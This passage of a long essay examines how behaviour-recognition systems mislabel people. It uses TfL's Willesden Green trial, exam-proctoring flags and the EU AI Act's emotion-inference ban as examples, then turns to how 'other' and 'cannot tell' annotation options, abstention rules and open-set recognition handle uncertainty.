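The consequences of being labelled a fare evader became much more serious during the trial, although the movement that triggered the label stayed the same. At first, a mistaken alert had few consequences. The system blurred faces, and station staff received no fare-evasion alerts because TfL and the unions were worried about violence. When TfL extended the trial by six months, it removed the blurring for people flagged as evading fares and arranged to keep images of repeat offenders for longer than the usual 14 days, so that inspectors could stop them. Staff then submitted too few reports to build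 a case against anybody.

TfL also wanted to detect "acts of aggression", but couldn't, partly because of the training data this would have needed. It changed the trigger to raised arms, which it calls "common behaviour linked to acts of aggression". The dashboard category was named "Arms raised, acts of aggression" and generated 66 alerts. No incidents of violence against staff at the station were reported during the trial. Some alerts came from staff testing the system, and passengers may have threatened one another without anyone reporting it, so the figures don't show that all 66 alerts were false, or that the trigger detected aggression.

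O'Malley explains in *Test tube* that the software used raised arms as a trigger because people often raise their arms in violent situations, for example to surrender. He reports that it sometimes flagged people who had just raised their arms, but judges it "good enough". TfL had also noticed that a member of staff who felt threatened and couldn't reach a radio could raise both arms to call for help. The same detected gesture might then come from an attacker, a victim, an employee asking for assistance or somebody waving to a friend. "Arms raised" would describe all four accurately, and a supervisor who read only those words would know to look at the picture before deciding. "Acts of aggression" adds an interpretation that the software had not established.

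Some triggers worked well because the intended response was to check on someone. The system detected several real falls under "person on floor". It also flagged people sitting on the platform with their legs over the edge, and people sleeping rough or begging at the entrances. A supervisor could reasonably look at each of these situations, different as they are. The software also generated 59 alerts for wheelchairs, so that staff could help passengers who didn't know that the station had no lift. Whether detecting a wheelchair is objectionable therefore depends largely on whether staff are alerted to offer help or to treat the passenger as a problem.

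People sitting on a bench for more than ten minutes triggered another 1,953 alerts. TfL had based some of its time limits on how people behaved before suicide attempts, and a kind word to someone who is only resting does little harm. If the same rule had triggered a label such as "loitering", older people who need to sit down more often might have drawn unwelcome attention from security staff.

### Whether the label, the model or the policy was at fault

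From the outside, all these mistakes look like false alarms. TfL's report is unusually useful because it contains enough detail to separate several causes:

| Alert | What set it off | Main fault | TfL's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailgating | Adults with children | The label treated going through together as fare evasion | Ignored people shorter than the gate |
| E-scooter | Children's scooters | The model could not tell the two apart | Switched the alert off |
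| Litter | Newspapers and cups that passengers had left | The policy of alerting staff to every item | Switched the alert off |
| Platform-end gate | Train drivers doing their jobs | The policy of alerting staff to anyone who passed | Removed one gate from the system |

Better training data might have fixed the e-scooter alert. It would not have helped with litter, because the model was already very accurate there and staff were tired of alerts about paper cups. More examples of tailgating could even have caused more mistakes with families, because the model would have become better at spotting two people at one gate.

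The e-scooter case also shows how a broad heading can make statistics misleading. TfL filed bicycles and e-scooters under "Crime and Anti-Social Behaviour", where they made up 644 of 720 alerts, or 89%. Someone who saw only the total might think the station had a crime problem, when many of the alerts were for ordinary bicycles and children's scooters.

This case report contains more information than most, but it can't show which passengers the system misjudged most often. Its figures include TfL's simulations, in which staff pretended to fall and a police officer carried weapons through the closed station. It gives the number of alerts that supervisors acknowledged, but an acknowledged alert isn't necessarily correct. Supervisors could also mark an alert as "invalid", as valid and needing action, or as valid but needing none. Those responses would be a good start for an audit, because they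 separate wrong detections from correct ones that needed no action.

To compare error rates between groups, researchers would also have to watch footage that triggered no alert. If the software wrongly flagged 30 disabled passengers, for example, they could not calculate an error rate without knowing how many disabled passengers had used the station. TfL staff watched hours of recordings to find fare evasion that the software had missed, but they did so to improve the model. To compare errors by age or disability, someone would have had to record those characteristics, which would be difficult if faces were blurred and intrusive if they were not.

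Gutha found that research papers rarely describe who is in the training videos. Gutha also discusses Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 distinction between bias that a system inherits from society, bias that comes from technical choices, and "emergent" bias, which appears only once people use the system. The tailgating problem was emergent, because the rule seemed reasonable until the system was in use during the first school run.

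TfL's public replies mostly concerned privacy and expansion. Lydall's *AI trials on Tube to tackle the £130m scourge of fare dodging* quotes TfL's director of security, Siwan Hayward, who said that the technology was not a "facial recognition tool" and had detected attempts to evade fares. A spokesperson told O'Malley that TfL would consult local communities and experts before any wider use. These assurances are relevant, but a system can still mislabel a parent without identifying them. TfL has since tried a narrower task at another station, Custom House. The BBC's *TfL aims to use more AI to improve platform safety* describes software there that looks for objects on the rails. Detecting an object on the rails requires much less interpretation than judging whether a passenger is aggressive.

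### Looking away in an online exam

Exam monitoring software uses students' own webcams to flag moments of possible cheating for review. Common triggers include looking away from the screen, leaving the picture and having another person in view. "Looked left for eight seconds" is a form label that anybody can check, but "suspicious" adds a guess about why the student looked away.

Disability advocates object that this guess is often unfair to students whose bodies or attention work differently. A student with Tourette syndrome may jerk her head several times a minute, and one with ADHD may get up and walk around. An autistic student may rock, look at a blank wall to think, or close his eyes to concentrate, as one of Kapp and colleagues' participants did.

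Even a small group can receive a large share of the false flags. In this invented example, 1,000 students take an exam honestly, and 50 of them often move or look away because of a disability:

| Honest students | Number | Share flagged | Students flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often move or look away because of a disability | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Everyone else | 950 | 4% | 38 |

The disabled students make up 5% of the honest candidates but 34% of those wrongly flagged. A university that looked only at the overall false-flag rate of 5.8% would miss this difference. To detect it, staff would need to record which flags they dismissed and compare the rates for students with and without relevant disabilities. Some students would prefer not to disclose a disability for that purpose.

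Companies that sell this software generally reply that it doesn't decide who cheated, because a member of staff reviews each flag. That review protects students if the reviewer has time, can see what happened before and after the flagged moment, and knows about any disability the student has. At Willesden Green, though, some supervisors took hours or days to acknowledge alerts, and TfL eventually set the system to acknowledge them automatically after one hour. It did the same for fare evasion alerts because its revenue team got too many, over 300 on some days. A lecturer with 58 flagged recordings and a deadline for marks might also start to rely on the software's flags.

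Even a student whom the lecturer clears may have had to explain a tic to a stranger, or spent the exam trying to suppress it. If the error rate is based on final decisions, that student's case still counts as a success.

Telling staff in advance which movements to ignore would help students with a diagnosis, and describing movements neutrally would also help those without one. If the software recorded "looked away 14 times" instead of ranking students by suspicion, the reviewer would still have to decide what the movements meant, but would not start with a judgement that the student looked suspicious. Neutral records would make some cheating harder to find, and a university might reasonably prefer an exam in which looking at notes brings no advantage.

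### The European ban on inferring emotions

Schools and employers can also buy systems that score people's feelings or attention. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) prohibits selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and remains in force at the end of 2026. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

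The Act's preamble gives reasons close to those of the emotion researchers. It says that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person doesn't always express the same emotion in the same way. It also criticises these systems for limited reliability and a lack of specificity, the two properties that Barrett and colleagues examined in their review. Another reason it gives is the imbalance of power at work and in education. Because of that imbalance, an employee whom a program labels "irritated" may be unable to dispute the label.

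The definition depends on a distinction similar to the one between form labels and meaning labels. The Act covers systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or movements. According to the preamble, detecting a smile, a hand movement or a raised voice doesn't count unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A call centre could therefore use software that reports how loudly an employee speaks, but not software that labels the employee "angry" based on loudness. The definition also excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness, so a system that warns a lorry driver about drowsiness is not an emotion recognition system.

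"Attentive" is harder to classify because it describes a state of mind but isn't among the preamble's examples of emotions, which include happiness, anger, shame and satisfaction. A program that only measures how long a pupil faces the board seems to describe movement, but if it reports that the pupil is bored, it has inferred a feeling. A teacher who sees a low "attention" score may make the same inference without the program's help, so a pupil who listens best while looking at the floor could still be judged bored.

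An employer might also argue that the safety exception covers detecting anger to prevent violence, but the reasons for doubting that software can recognise anger would still apply.

Most of the systems described above fall outside the ban. Passengers in a station are not at work or in education, and the London trial took place outside the EU, before the Act existed. Exam software that tracks only a student's gaze infers no emotion. The Act classes software for detecting prohibited behaviour during tests as "high-risk", which makes it legal but subject to duties such as data quality and human oversight. These duties take effect later than the ban. They could lead a supplier to test its software on students with tics, but don't require it to stop using the word "suspicious".

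## What happens when annotators may answer "other" or "cannot tell"

Supervisors at Willesden Green could mark an alert as invalid. The annotators whose labels train such systems often can't reject every label on their list. If they see an unlisted behaviour, they have to pick the closest label, and the dataset stores that guess as though they had been sure of it.

The case for an unknown category starts from the fact that a stored label doesn't show whether the annotator was confident or forced to guess. Models are therefore trained on both kinds of label alike, and researchers who later inspect the data can't separate them. Voting among annotators may not remove the guesses, because annotators who don't recognise a gesture will tend to choose the same similar-looking one from the list.

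An explicit "other" answer shows where the list of labels failed, so the dataset's builders can improve it. Annotators also don't have to attach a label such as "aggressive" to a person without good grounds. The option should have little effect on easy clips, since an annotator who sees somebody sit down can still answer "sitting".

### One clip, ten annotators

In this invented example, a silent clip shows an elderly woman at a bus stop. She presses her palms together and dips her head towards somebody outside the frame, a neighbour whom she is greeting. The list offers "praying", "begging" and "apologising". Ten annotators might answer like this:

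| Answer | List only | With "other" and "cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|
| Praying | 6 | 2 |
| Begging | 3 | 1 |
| Apologising | 1 | 0 |
| Other | not offered | 4 |
| Cannot tell | not offered | 3 |
| Stored label under a majority rule | "praying" | none |

Storing the first set of answers as a soft label (60% praying, 30% begging and 10% apologising) would preserve the disagreement, but all three answers would still be wrong. In the second set, seven of the ten annotators chose none of the listed labels. If the four who chose "other" also typed "greeting", the builders would know which label to add.

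The benefit depends on what the team does with the seven "other" and "cannot tell" answers. If it deletes them and recalculates, "praying" has two of the three remaining votes, or 67%, which is more than it had under forced choice. The wrong label would look more certain because the team had discarded the annotators' doubt.

### Experiments with "none of these terms are correct"

The most direct tests of an "other" or "cannot tell" option come from research on faces, where critics had long suspected that forced choice produced some of the agreement between viewers. Russell (1993) reported in *Forced-choice response format in the study of facial expression* that forced choice can produce a consensus on the wrong answer, and that the most popular label for a face can change when the list of options changes.

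In *The forced-choice paradigm and the perception of facial expressions of emotion*, Frank and Stennett (2001) gave participants a list of emotion words and the option "none of these terms are correct". Agreement on the expected words remained above chance, and the pattern stayed the same when the researchers added four more emotions to the list. Participants no longer agreed on incorrect words, and they chose "none" when they saw a novel expression.

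That is encouraging for dataset builders, because the option removed spurious agreement without eliminating the agreement researchers had expected. But above-chance agreement can still include many errors. Annotators may also find it easier to reject the listed labels for a novel expression than for an unfamiliar action that resembles a listed one, as the woman's greeting resembles prayer.

In *Culture and Facial Expression*, Haidt and Keltner (1999) showed 14 expressions to 40 people in the United States and 40 in India. Before offering a list of emotions, they asked what had happened to make the person pull that face. The situations people described, and the emotion words they used unprompted, showed that they recognized most of the expressions well. A forced-choice task with the same faces then confirmed these findings, so the list can't have created all of the agreement.

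Haidt and Keltner found a gradient in how well people recognise expressions across cultures, not a neat division between expressions they recognise and expressions they don't. With a fixed list of emotions, annotators might therefore need "cannot tell" much more often for some labels than for others, and a team could use those rates to decide which labels to drop.

*The effect of forced choice on facial emotion recognition* also supports the method, concluding from a comparison with answers in people's own words that forced choice does reflect how well people recognise emotions. The study's images are meant for uses such as diagnosing difficulties with emotion recognition, where pictures can be chosen to match the listed words. Annotators of ordinary video, however, may get a clip that none of the words on their list fits.

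### Choosing by elimination

People can agree on a label by ruling out the alternatives, without recognising what they see. *Context Facilitates Performance on a Classic Cross-Cultural Emotion Perception Task* (Hoemann, Crittenden and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment by DiGirolamo and Russell (2017) in which this process of elimination raised agreement among participants.

Simple arithmetic shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that a share *s* of viewers recognise an expression, and the others guess at random among the *m* words they haven't ruled out, which include the expected one. The share who choose the expected word is

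$$A = s + \frac{1-s}{m}$$

If 40% of viewers recognise the expression and the others guess among six words, 50% of all viewers choose the expected word. If the others can rule out four of the wrong words, the figure rises to 70%. If they can rule out all five, everybody chooses the expected word, though only 40% recognise the expression. With a "cannot tell" option that everyone used honestly, 40% would choose the expected word in each case.

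Hoemann and colleagues tested whether a task could itself make emotion recognition appear universal. In this kind of task, participants hear a brief story about an emotion and choose the face or sound that goes with it. The team made up a vocal sound for each of six emotion concepts that have no English equivalent and are not thought to be universal. Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania and participants in China and the United States all chose the intended sounds more often than chance. Universality can't explain this agreement, because the team had invented the sounds, yet researchers usually treat such a result as evidence that an emotion is universal.

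The words and stories in these tasks also influence what people see. Hoemann and colleagues cite earlier work in which participants labelled scowling faces "determined" or "puzzled" after hearing stories about those states rather than about anger. In another experiment, children learned to call an artificial blowfish face "pax". Reading "Is this person begging?" before watching the woman at the bus stop may influence an annotator in a similar way, and a "cannot tell" button would only partly counteract this.

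Elimination doesn't account for every result. "Contempt" is a disputed case because people often pick the word from a list but seldom offer it unprompted. Matsumoto and Ekman (2004) concluded that elimination did not explain this difference. They also cited Ekman's earlier reply to critics of forced choice, in which he noted that researchers had obtained comparable results with short stories and with free responses.

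For annotation, whether agreement on a label means recognition matters more than whether basic emotions are universal. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* notes that viewers may converge on a label merely because it is the best one available. A dataset builder who sees 90% agreement on "praying" can't rule this out unless the annotators had some way to reject every label.

### Would annotators use it to avoid work?

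The main practical objection to offering these answers comes from survey research. Krosnick and colleagues (2002) analysed face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990 and found that offering a "no opinion" answer discouraged people from working out what they thought. Survey researchers call skipping that effort "satisficing". The option reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality, and many polling organisations have followed the advice to leave it out.

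Paid annotators have an even clearer motive to overuse "cannot tell". If someone who earns a fixed fee per clip needs 20 seconds to judge a clip properly and 2 seconds to click "cannot tell", clicking it every time would raise their hourly pay tenfold.

Later evidence is more mixed. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, ran a preregistered online experiment with 4,810 Americans. They asked everyone whether they supported or opposed eight policies, but offered "don't know" only to a randomly chosen part of the sample. Later in the survey, some people had to answer again without that option. One of them, who had no view on the federal estate tax, complained that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

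As Krosnick's team would have predicted, people gave fewer substantive answers when they could say "don't know", and those who knew less about politics used the option more. But people who were offered the option and still gave an opinion were more confident in it than people who weren't offered it. On some issues the option also changed the estimate of public opinion, generally by one to three percentage points. It substantially changed the gaps between social groups on questions that required more knowledge, but changed them little on prominent issues.

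If annotators behave like respondents to opinion polls, "cannot tell" would be most useful for labels that require knowledge they may lack, such as "distressed". On a question like "Is anyone in the picture?", the people who choose it might mostly be in a hurry. The comparison is imperfect because annotators describe somebody else, not their own views. Research on factual survey questions is closer, and Elkjær and Wlezien cite a 2011 study by Luskin and Bullock in which "don't know" usually indicated a lack of knowledge.

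The finding about gaps between groups is particularly relevant to cultural bias. In another invented example, annotators label pupils in their own country and in one other as "engaged" or "not engaged". In both countries, 80% of pupils are engaged. The annotators can judge 90% of the clips from home but only 50% of those from abroad, and when they have to guess, they are equally likely to give either answer.

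| | Pupils at home | Pupils abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "engaged" under forced choice | 77% | 65% |
| Labelled "engaged" among clips judged, with "cannot tell" available | 80% | 80% |
| Labelled "cannot tell" | 10% | 50% |

Guessing makes equally engaged groups of pupils appear to differ by 12 points. Allowing "cannot tell" removes that difference, and the last row shows how poorly the annotators understand the foreign clips. The 80% is correct only if the clips they can judge are typical. If they recognised engagement abroad only in pupils who smiled at the teacher, the remaining labels would still be biased.

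The option also can't help when annotators misread someone without realising it, as Brewer and colleagues' viewers sometimes did with autistic people's facial expressions. For such mistakes, a project needs other annotators or information from the person in the clip.

### What builders do with the answers

Piergiovanni and Ryoo report that annotators of the AViD dataset answered "other" for about 100,000 of some 500,000 clips, and that their written descriptions led to 159 additional actions. Adding these to the initial 736 would give 895, but the reported total is 887, perhaps because the team merged or dropped a few.

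"Other" meant only that none of the network's few suggestions for a clip fitted, so a fifth of the clips getting that answer doesn't mean the list had an enormous gap. If the network suggested "jogging" and "clapping" for a man digging, an annotator would rightly answer "other" even though "digging" was on the list. Piergiovanni and Ryoo treat the number as a sign that the network did badly on those clips. The 159 added actions are better evidence of the size of the gap in the list than the 100,000 clips.

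The quality checks may also have discouraged some people from using the option. Each task included one video with a known label from an existing dataset, and the team rejected the annotations of anyone who got it wrong. An annotator who didn't recognise the action in that video and answered "other" would have lost credit for the whole task. After one such rejection, they might choose a plausible listed label to avoid another.

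Even when annotators describe an action, it may be too rare to get its own label. "Cutting strawberries" had too few clips, so the team filed them under "cutting fruit". That works well when a broader label exists. Hand-flapping would have no obvious broader label among sports and household tasks, and if a team dropped it for lack of clips, the dataset would again have no label for it.

AffectNet's builders and some later users left the faces marked "None" or "Uncertain" out of training. That is sensible when training a classifier of eight expressions, but the discarded images could still help evaluate the choice of those eight. If "None" were twice as common for children as for adults, for example, the eight expressions would probably suit children less well. FER+, another collection of labelled faces, has an "unknown" column that allows a similar check.

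*AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024), a text dataset, shows how a third answer can disappear without anyone deleting it. It contains 2,400 sentences from Reddit, collected to detect language that demeans autistic people. Nine trained annotators, at least three of them neurodivergent, worked in groups of three. They labelled each sentence "ableist", "not ableist" or "needs more context", and could read the sentences before and after it. The last label covered both sentences that remained ambiguous and sentences that had nothing to do with disability, so it mixed "cannot tell" with something close to "no action". It made up 595 of the 7,200 labels, about 8%.

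To calculate agreement, Rizvi and colleagues merged "needs more context" with "not ableist". Their annotators had advised them, correctly, that unrelated sentences could count as not ableist. But when a sentence is ambiguous, the merger records "I can't tell" as "no". If two annotators ask for more context and the third answers "not ableist", the merged data show unanimous agreement. Even after the merger, average agreement was low, with a multi-annotator kappa of 0.25.

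The finished dataset labels every sentence as containing ableist language or not. The team had a good reason to lean towards "not ableist" in doubtful cases, because a false accusation might censor an autistic person who was asking for advice. But this is a judgement about which mistake would do more harm, not about what the sentence means, and a model trained on the merged labels cannot learn the difference.

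Rizvi and colleagues also asked four language models about the sentences and told them to answer 0 for no or 1 for yes. Unlike the human annotators, the models could not ask for context, so some of the disagreement between models and people may come from sentences that neither could settle.

Kinetics handled doubt much as the merged AUTALIC labels did, by counting "unsure" as a failure to confirm the action. Rizvi and colleagues, however, released every AUTALIC annotator's individual answer, so anyone who dislikes the merger can undo it. Storing a few thousand extra answers takes almost no space, so there is little excuse for publishing only the winning label in a new dataset.

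### The people who end up in "other"

Star and Bowker, who wrote *Sorting Things Out*, later raised an ethical objection in *Enacting silence* (2007), warning that residual categories can silence the people a system places in them. Star (2010) observes in *Residual Categories* that such categories exist almost everywhere people must choose from a list, and that things end up in them for many different reasons.

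In a video dataset, the woman greeting her neighbour, an autistic boy flapping his hands and a Deaf audience applauding could all be labelled "other". The dataset's builders would know that three clips didn't fit the list, but they couldn't tell from the label that each clip needed a different new category. The American Time Use Survey limits this problem by using separate "other" codes for different kinds of activity, such as sport.

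When a label set lacks categories for some people's behaviour, deleting the clips marked "other" also reduces those people's share of the dataset. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 clips show children who stim, and that annotators mark 50 of those clips "other", along with 90 of the remaining 900. If the team discards everything marked "other", 860 clips remain, and the share showing children who stim falls from 10% to 5.8%.

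Supporters of the option can reply that forced choice silences people more thoroughly. If the dataset labels the woman's greeting "praying", nothing in it suggests a problem with the list of labels, whereas a clip marked "other" can at least be counted and watched again. This reply is convincing if somebody does watch the clip again. Otherwise, the option may even keep a bad list in use, because annotators who would have complained about a missing label can click "other" and move on.

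Star proposes that including people's lived experience could ease some of the moral difficulties of these systems. For the clips in this example, a team could invite Deaf and autistic people to review those labelled "other" and suggest names for the behaviours they recognise. A label for stimming could help a carer's app avoid reporting it as distress, but it could also let a surveillance company search its footage for autistic people. Some groups may reasonably prefer to keep their behaviours in "other" until they know who will use the dataset.

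### Making the option useful

Separating "other" from "cannot tell" is the easiest improvement. *Scale-sensitive response behavior* lists five explanations that Krosnick and Fabrigar gave in 1997 for why survey respondents choose "don't know", apart from not knowing. Respondents may have mixed views or neutral views that the available answers don't allow for, not understand the question, be unsure what the points on a scale mean, or want to save effort.

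Each has a rough equivalent in annotation:

| Why an annotator might click a single "unknown" button | What the team could do |
|---|---|
| Two labels fit equally well | Allow both, or redraw the boundary between them |
| Nothing relevant happens | Offer "no action" |
| The instructions are confusing | Rewrite them |
| The definition of a label is vague | Add examples |
| The annotator wants to finish quickly | Check their work on easy clips |

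Separate buttons for all of these would slow annotators down and might lead them to choose carelessly. It would be better to offer "other", "cannot tell" and "no action", then ask for a short reason. For "other", annotators could type a few words, as they did for AViD. For "cannot tell", they could pick from reasons such as "face hidden", "clip too short" or "unfamiliar custom". If they picked "unfamiliar custom", the team would know to send the clip to somebody from the place where it was filmed, since a longer clip might not help.

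Asking for a reason also reduces the temptation to click "cannot tell" to avoid work. If giving the reason takes about as long as a proper judgement, an annotator who earns a fixed fee per clip gains nothing by skipping the judgement. But if it takes a minute, guessing is quicker, and annotators are pushed to pick a label even when unsure, as in forced choice. Paying by the hour would weaken both incentives, though some annotators might then work more slowly.

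Test clips can show whether annotators overuse or underuse these options. Someone who answers "cannot tell" for a clear video of a man falling off a ladder is probably not paying attention. To detect underuse, the team could include a few clips of behaviour that it knows is missing from the list, much as Frank and Stennett showed their participants a novel expression. An annotator who confidently gives each of these clips a listed label may be guessing elsewhere too. Most attention checks test only for overuse, so they favour annotators who always choose a listed label.

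Somebody then has to review the answers. At 15 seconds a clip, going through 100,000 "other" clips would take about 417 hours. A random sample of 1,000 would take about four, and would almost certainly include several examples of any behaviour that made up 1% of the pile. For a behaviour that made up 0.1%, the chance of missing it entirely would be

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

A random sample is most likely to miss small groups. A team could reduce that risk by grouping the typed descriptions first and sampling from every group, or by taking extra clips from places and ages where "other" is unusually common. Reviewing the first few thousand clips before labelling the rest would also take less work than adding a missing category at the end.

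When the team adds a label, it needs to check clips that already have a label as well as those marked "other". In the bus stop example, two annotators still answered "praying" when they had other options. With two or three annotators per clip, those two could have been the majority. Some greetings would then already be in the dataset as prayers, so the team would have to recheck the clips labelled "praying" too.

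## Training and testing models that can answer "unknown"

Anyone training a model on a dataset has to decide how to handle the clips that annotators labelled "other", "cannot tell" or "no action". A careless choice can produce a model that assigns an action to every clip, even though the annotators often declined to do so.

### What training does with an unknown label

A classifier learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly its output matches the stored labels. The usual loss for one clip is

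$$L = -\ln p_y$$

where *p*<sub>y</sub> is the probability that the network gives to the stored label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. If the stored answer is "unknown", there is no listed category to put into the formula, so the team needs another rule.

The woman at the bus stop greets a neighbour with her palms together, but the only available labels are "praying", "begging" and "apologising". The simplest rule is to drop her clip from the training data. When the network later processes a similar greeting, however, softmax will still divide all of the probability among those three labels.

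The team could instead keep the clip but leave it out of the loss. For a network that picks one category per clip, this has the same effect as dropping it. It is more useful for a network with a separate yes-or-no output for each label, because the team can leave out only the labels that are in doubt:

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k \left[\, y_k \ln p_k + (1-y_k)\ln(1-p_k) \,\right]$$

Here *y*<sub>k</sub> is 1 if label *k* applies and 0 if it doesn't, and *m*<sub>k</sub> is 0 if the annotator couldn't judge label *k* and 1 otherwise. If an annotator is sure that the woman isn't begging but can't tell whether she is praying, "begging" gets *y* = 0 and *m* = 1, and "praying" gets *m* = 0. If the annotator answers "other", all three labels get *y* = 0 and *m* = 1, so the network learns that none of them applies. When the answer is "cannot tell", the network learns nothing about the label in doubt.

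Another option is to add a category, K+1, for unknown clips. The network computes one more raw score, softmax divides the probability among K+1 categories, and the loss for the greeting is −ln *p*<sub>K+1</sub>. The model can now answer "unknown" directly, but it learns this category as it learns any other, from the clips given that label. Those clips may have nothing in common except that no listed label fits, unlike clips of "playing violin", which all show a violin. If most of the "unknown" clips show people stretching or yawning, the network will learn to recognise those actions, and it may still label an unfamiliar greeting "praying".

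"No action" is a more promising extra category, because people standing around in the training clips look much like people standing around anywhere else. Piergiovanni and Ryoo tested whether it helps by pretraining networks on AViD with and without the "no action" clips, then training them further on Charades. They scored the networks on naming the actions in a video and on finding when each one happens. The scores are mean average precision, which is higher when a network ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

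| Network and task | Without "no action" clips | With them |
|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-50, naming actions | 41.2 | 41.7 |
| 3D ResNet-50, finding when they happen | 18.7 | 23.2 |
| I3D, naming actions | 36.2 | 36.7 |
| I3D, finding when they happen | 17.3 | 19.7 |

Training with "no action" clips hardly helped networks name actions but considerably helped them time actions, which requires recognising when nothing relevant is happening. Piergiovanni and Ryoo give no margins of error, and the networks trained with these clips also had more video overall. But extra video alone would probably have improved both tasks, so the pattern suggests that the "no action" label itself was useful.

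### When it pays to abstain

A team can also leave the training as it is and let the finished model abstain, which means giving no label when its confidence is too low. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trace the idea to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. Chow's rule sets the confidence threshold by weighing how bad a mistake is against how bad it is to abstain.

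Suppose that a correct label costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and an abstention costs *c*. Giving a label with probability *p* has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so the best label to give is the most probable one. Abstaining costs *c* whatever the clip shows. The model should therefore abstain when 1 − *p*<sub>max</sub> is greater than *c*, or in other words when

$$p_{\max} < 1 - c$$

For the child running on the lawn, the invented classifier gave "celebrating" a probability of 0.665. If having a person check the clip is a fifth as bad as a wrong label, *c* is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8. Answering "celebrating" has an expected loss of 0.335, which is more than 0.2, so the model should abstain. If the check is half as bad as a wrong label, the threshold drops to 0.5 and the model should answer. With three categories, the highest probability is always at least one third, so the model would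 never abstain if *c* were above two thirds.

This version of the rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a home monitor gives "lying down" a probability of 0.9 and "fallen" a probability of 0.1, and *c* is 0.2, it answers "lying down" under this rule. But if missing a fall is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss from answering "lying down" is 0.1 × 20, or 2, and the expected loss from answering "fallen" is 0.9. The monitor should instead ask the person whether they are all right, because the loss from asking is still only 0.2.

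Chow's rule works well only if the model's probabilities are accurate. If a model gives its answers a probability of 0.9 but only half of them are right, the rule will make it answer far too often. Softmax also divides all of the probability among the listed labels, even when none of them is right, so a model can give a label high probability for a clip unlike anything in its training data. A confidence threshold therefore works better when the right answer is "cannot tell" than when it is "other".

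### Recognising an unfamiliar action

Open-set recognition tries to detect inputs that belong to none of the known categories, including kinds that nobody collected for training. Bao, Yu and Kong (2021), in *Evidential Deep Learning for Open Set Action Recognition*, did this by having a network estimate how much evidence a video contains for each action. The evidence *e*<sub>k</sub> can be zero but not negative. The network's probabilities and its overall uncertainty *u* are then

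$$p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (e_k + 1)$$

Three invented results for the bus stop list show what *u* adds to the highest probability:

| Evidence for "praying", "begging", "apologising" | Highest probability | Uncertainty *u* |
|---|---|---|
| 27, 0, 0 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| 14, 13, 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.8, Chow's rule would make the model abstain in both the second and third cases without distinguishing them. In the second, the network finds plenty of evidence, but it is split between two labels, which is a reason to answer "cannot tell". In the third, it finds no evidence for any listed label, which points to "other".

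The method needs no examples of unknown actions, and it outperformed earlier ones on several action recognition networks. Because a network can learn to recognise surfing by the sea and sky, Bao and colleagues added a component that discourages reliance on static scenery. Without such a correction, a network that has learned to recognise "celebrating" by the balloons might apply that label with high confidence to a clip of an autistic child flapping in distress at a birthday party.

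In *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition*, Berti, Pasquale and Natale (2026) compared several methods, including the extra category. They gave a network a few example videos of each of five actions, then a new clip. Half of the new clips showed some other action, which the network was supposed to reject. None of the actions in the test had appeared in training. The table gives the share of clips that one network, SAFSAR, correctly accepted or rejected after seeing five examples per action. Guessing would score 50%.

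| Dataset | Score threshold only | Extra "unknown" category | Comparison with the nearest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diving48 | 65.4% | 69.4% | 70.3% |
| SSv2 | 69.6% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| NTURGBD | 81.5% | 81.5% | 86.5% |
| HMDB51 | 72.4% | 64.3% | 77.0% |
| UCF101 | 91.3% | 57.5% | 91.5% |

The extra category slightly improved results on Diving48 and SSv2 but made them much worse on UCF101, where the network also became worse at identifying known actions. UCF101 and HMDB51 are small datasets whose actions are often recognisable from the setting. Berti and colleagues suspect that the network memorised the scenery in the "unknown" training clips instead of learning a general idea of an unfamiliar action.

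The method in the last column finds the listed action that a clip most resembles and subtracts that action's features from the clip's. A second, small network then uses the difference to predict whether the clip shows that action. This design is sensible for behaviour labels because the usual danger is that an unlisted action resembles a listed one.

Berti and colleagues also tried training networks to spread their probability evenly over unknown clips. For such clips, they added the term

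$$L_{\text{unknown}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \ln p_j$$

With three categories, this loss term is lowest, at 1.10, when each category has a probability of one third. Probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 give 1.41, so training would push them closer together, and a threshold could then label the clip "unknown". Adding the term to STRM, a weaker network, raised the share of correct decisions on NTURGBD from 50.9% to 75.8% but lowered accuracy on known actions by about three points. On three of the five datasets, STRM made more correct decisions with this term than with the nearest-action method.

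The SAFSAR results also support using raw scores for the threshold. On SSv2, the highest raw score detected unknown actions better than the highest softmax probability, as expected if softmax discards the overall size of the scores.

All of the unknown actions in these tests came from the same datasets as the known ones. The networks had to distinguish a new type of dive from the dives they were trained on, or detect an action that the dataset listed but their training labels left out. None of them were tested on behaviour that the dataset's builders had never thought to list, so the results may overstate how well the methods would handle stimming or an unfamiliar greeting.

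### Unfamiliar expressions

Unknown facial expressions are harder to detect than unknown actions because expressions differ less from one another. *Open-Set Facial Expression Recognition* (2024) describes experiments in which a network learned six of seven standard expressions and then had to detect the seventh as unknown. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a method ranks a random face with an unknown expression as more unfamiliar than a random face with a known one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the RAF-DB dataset, the paper's method averaged 0.909, compared with 0.497 for a softmax threshold.

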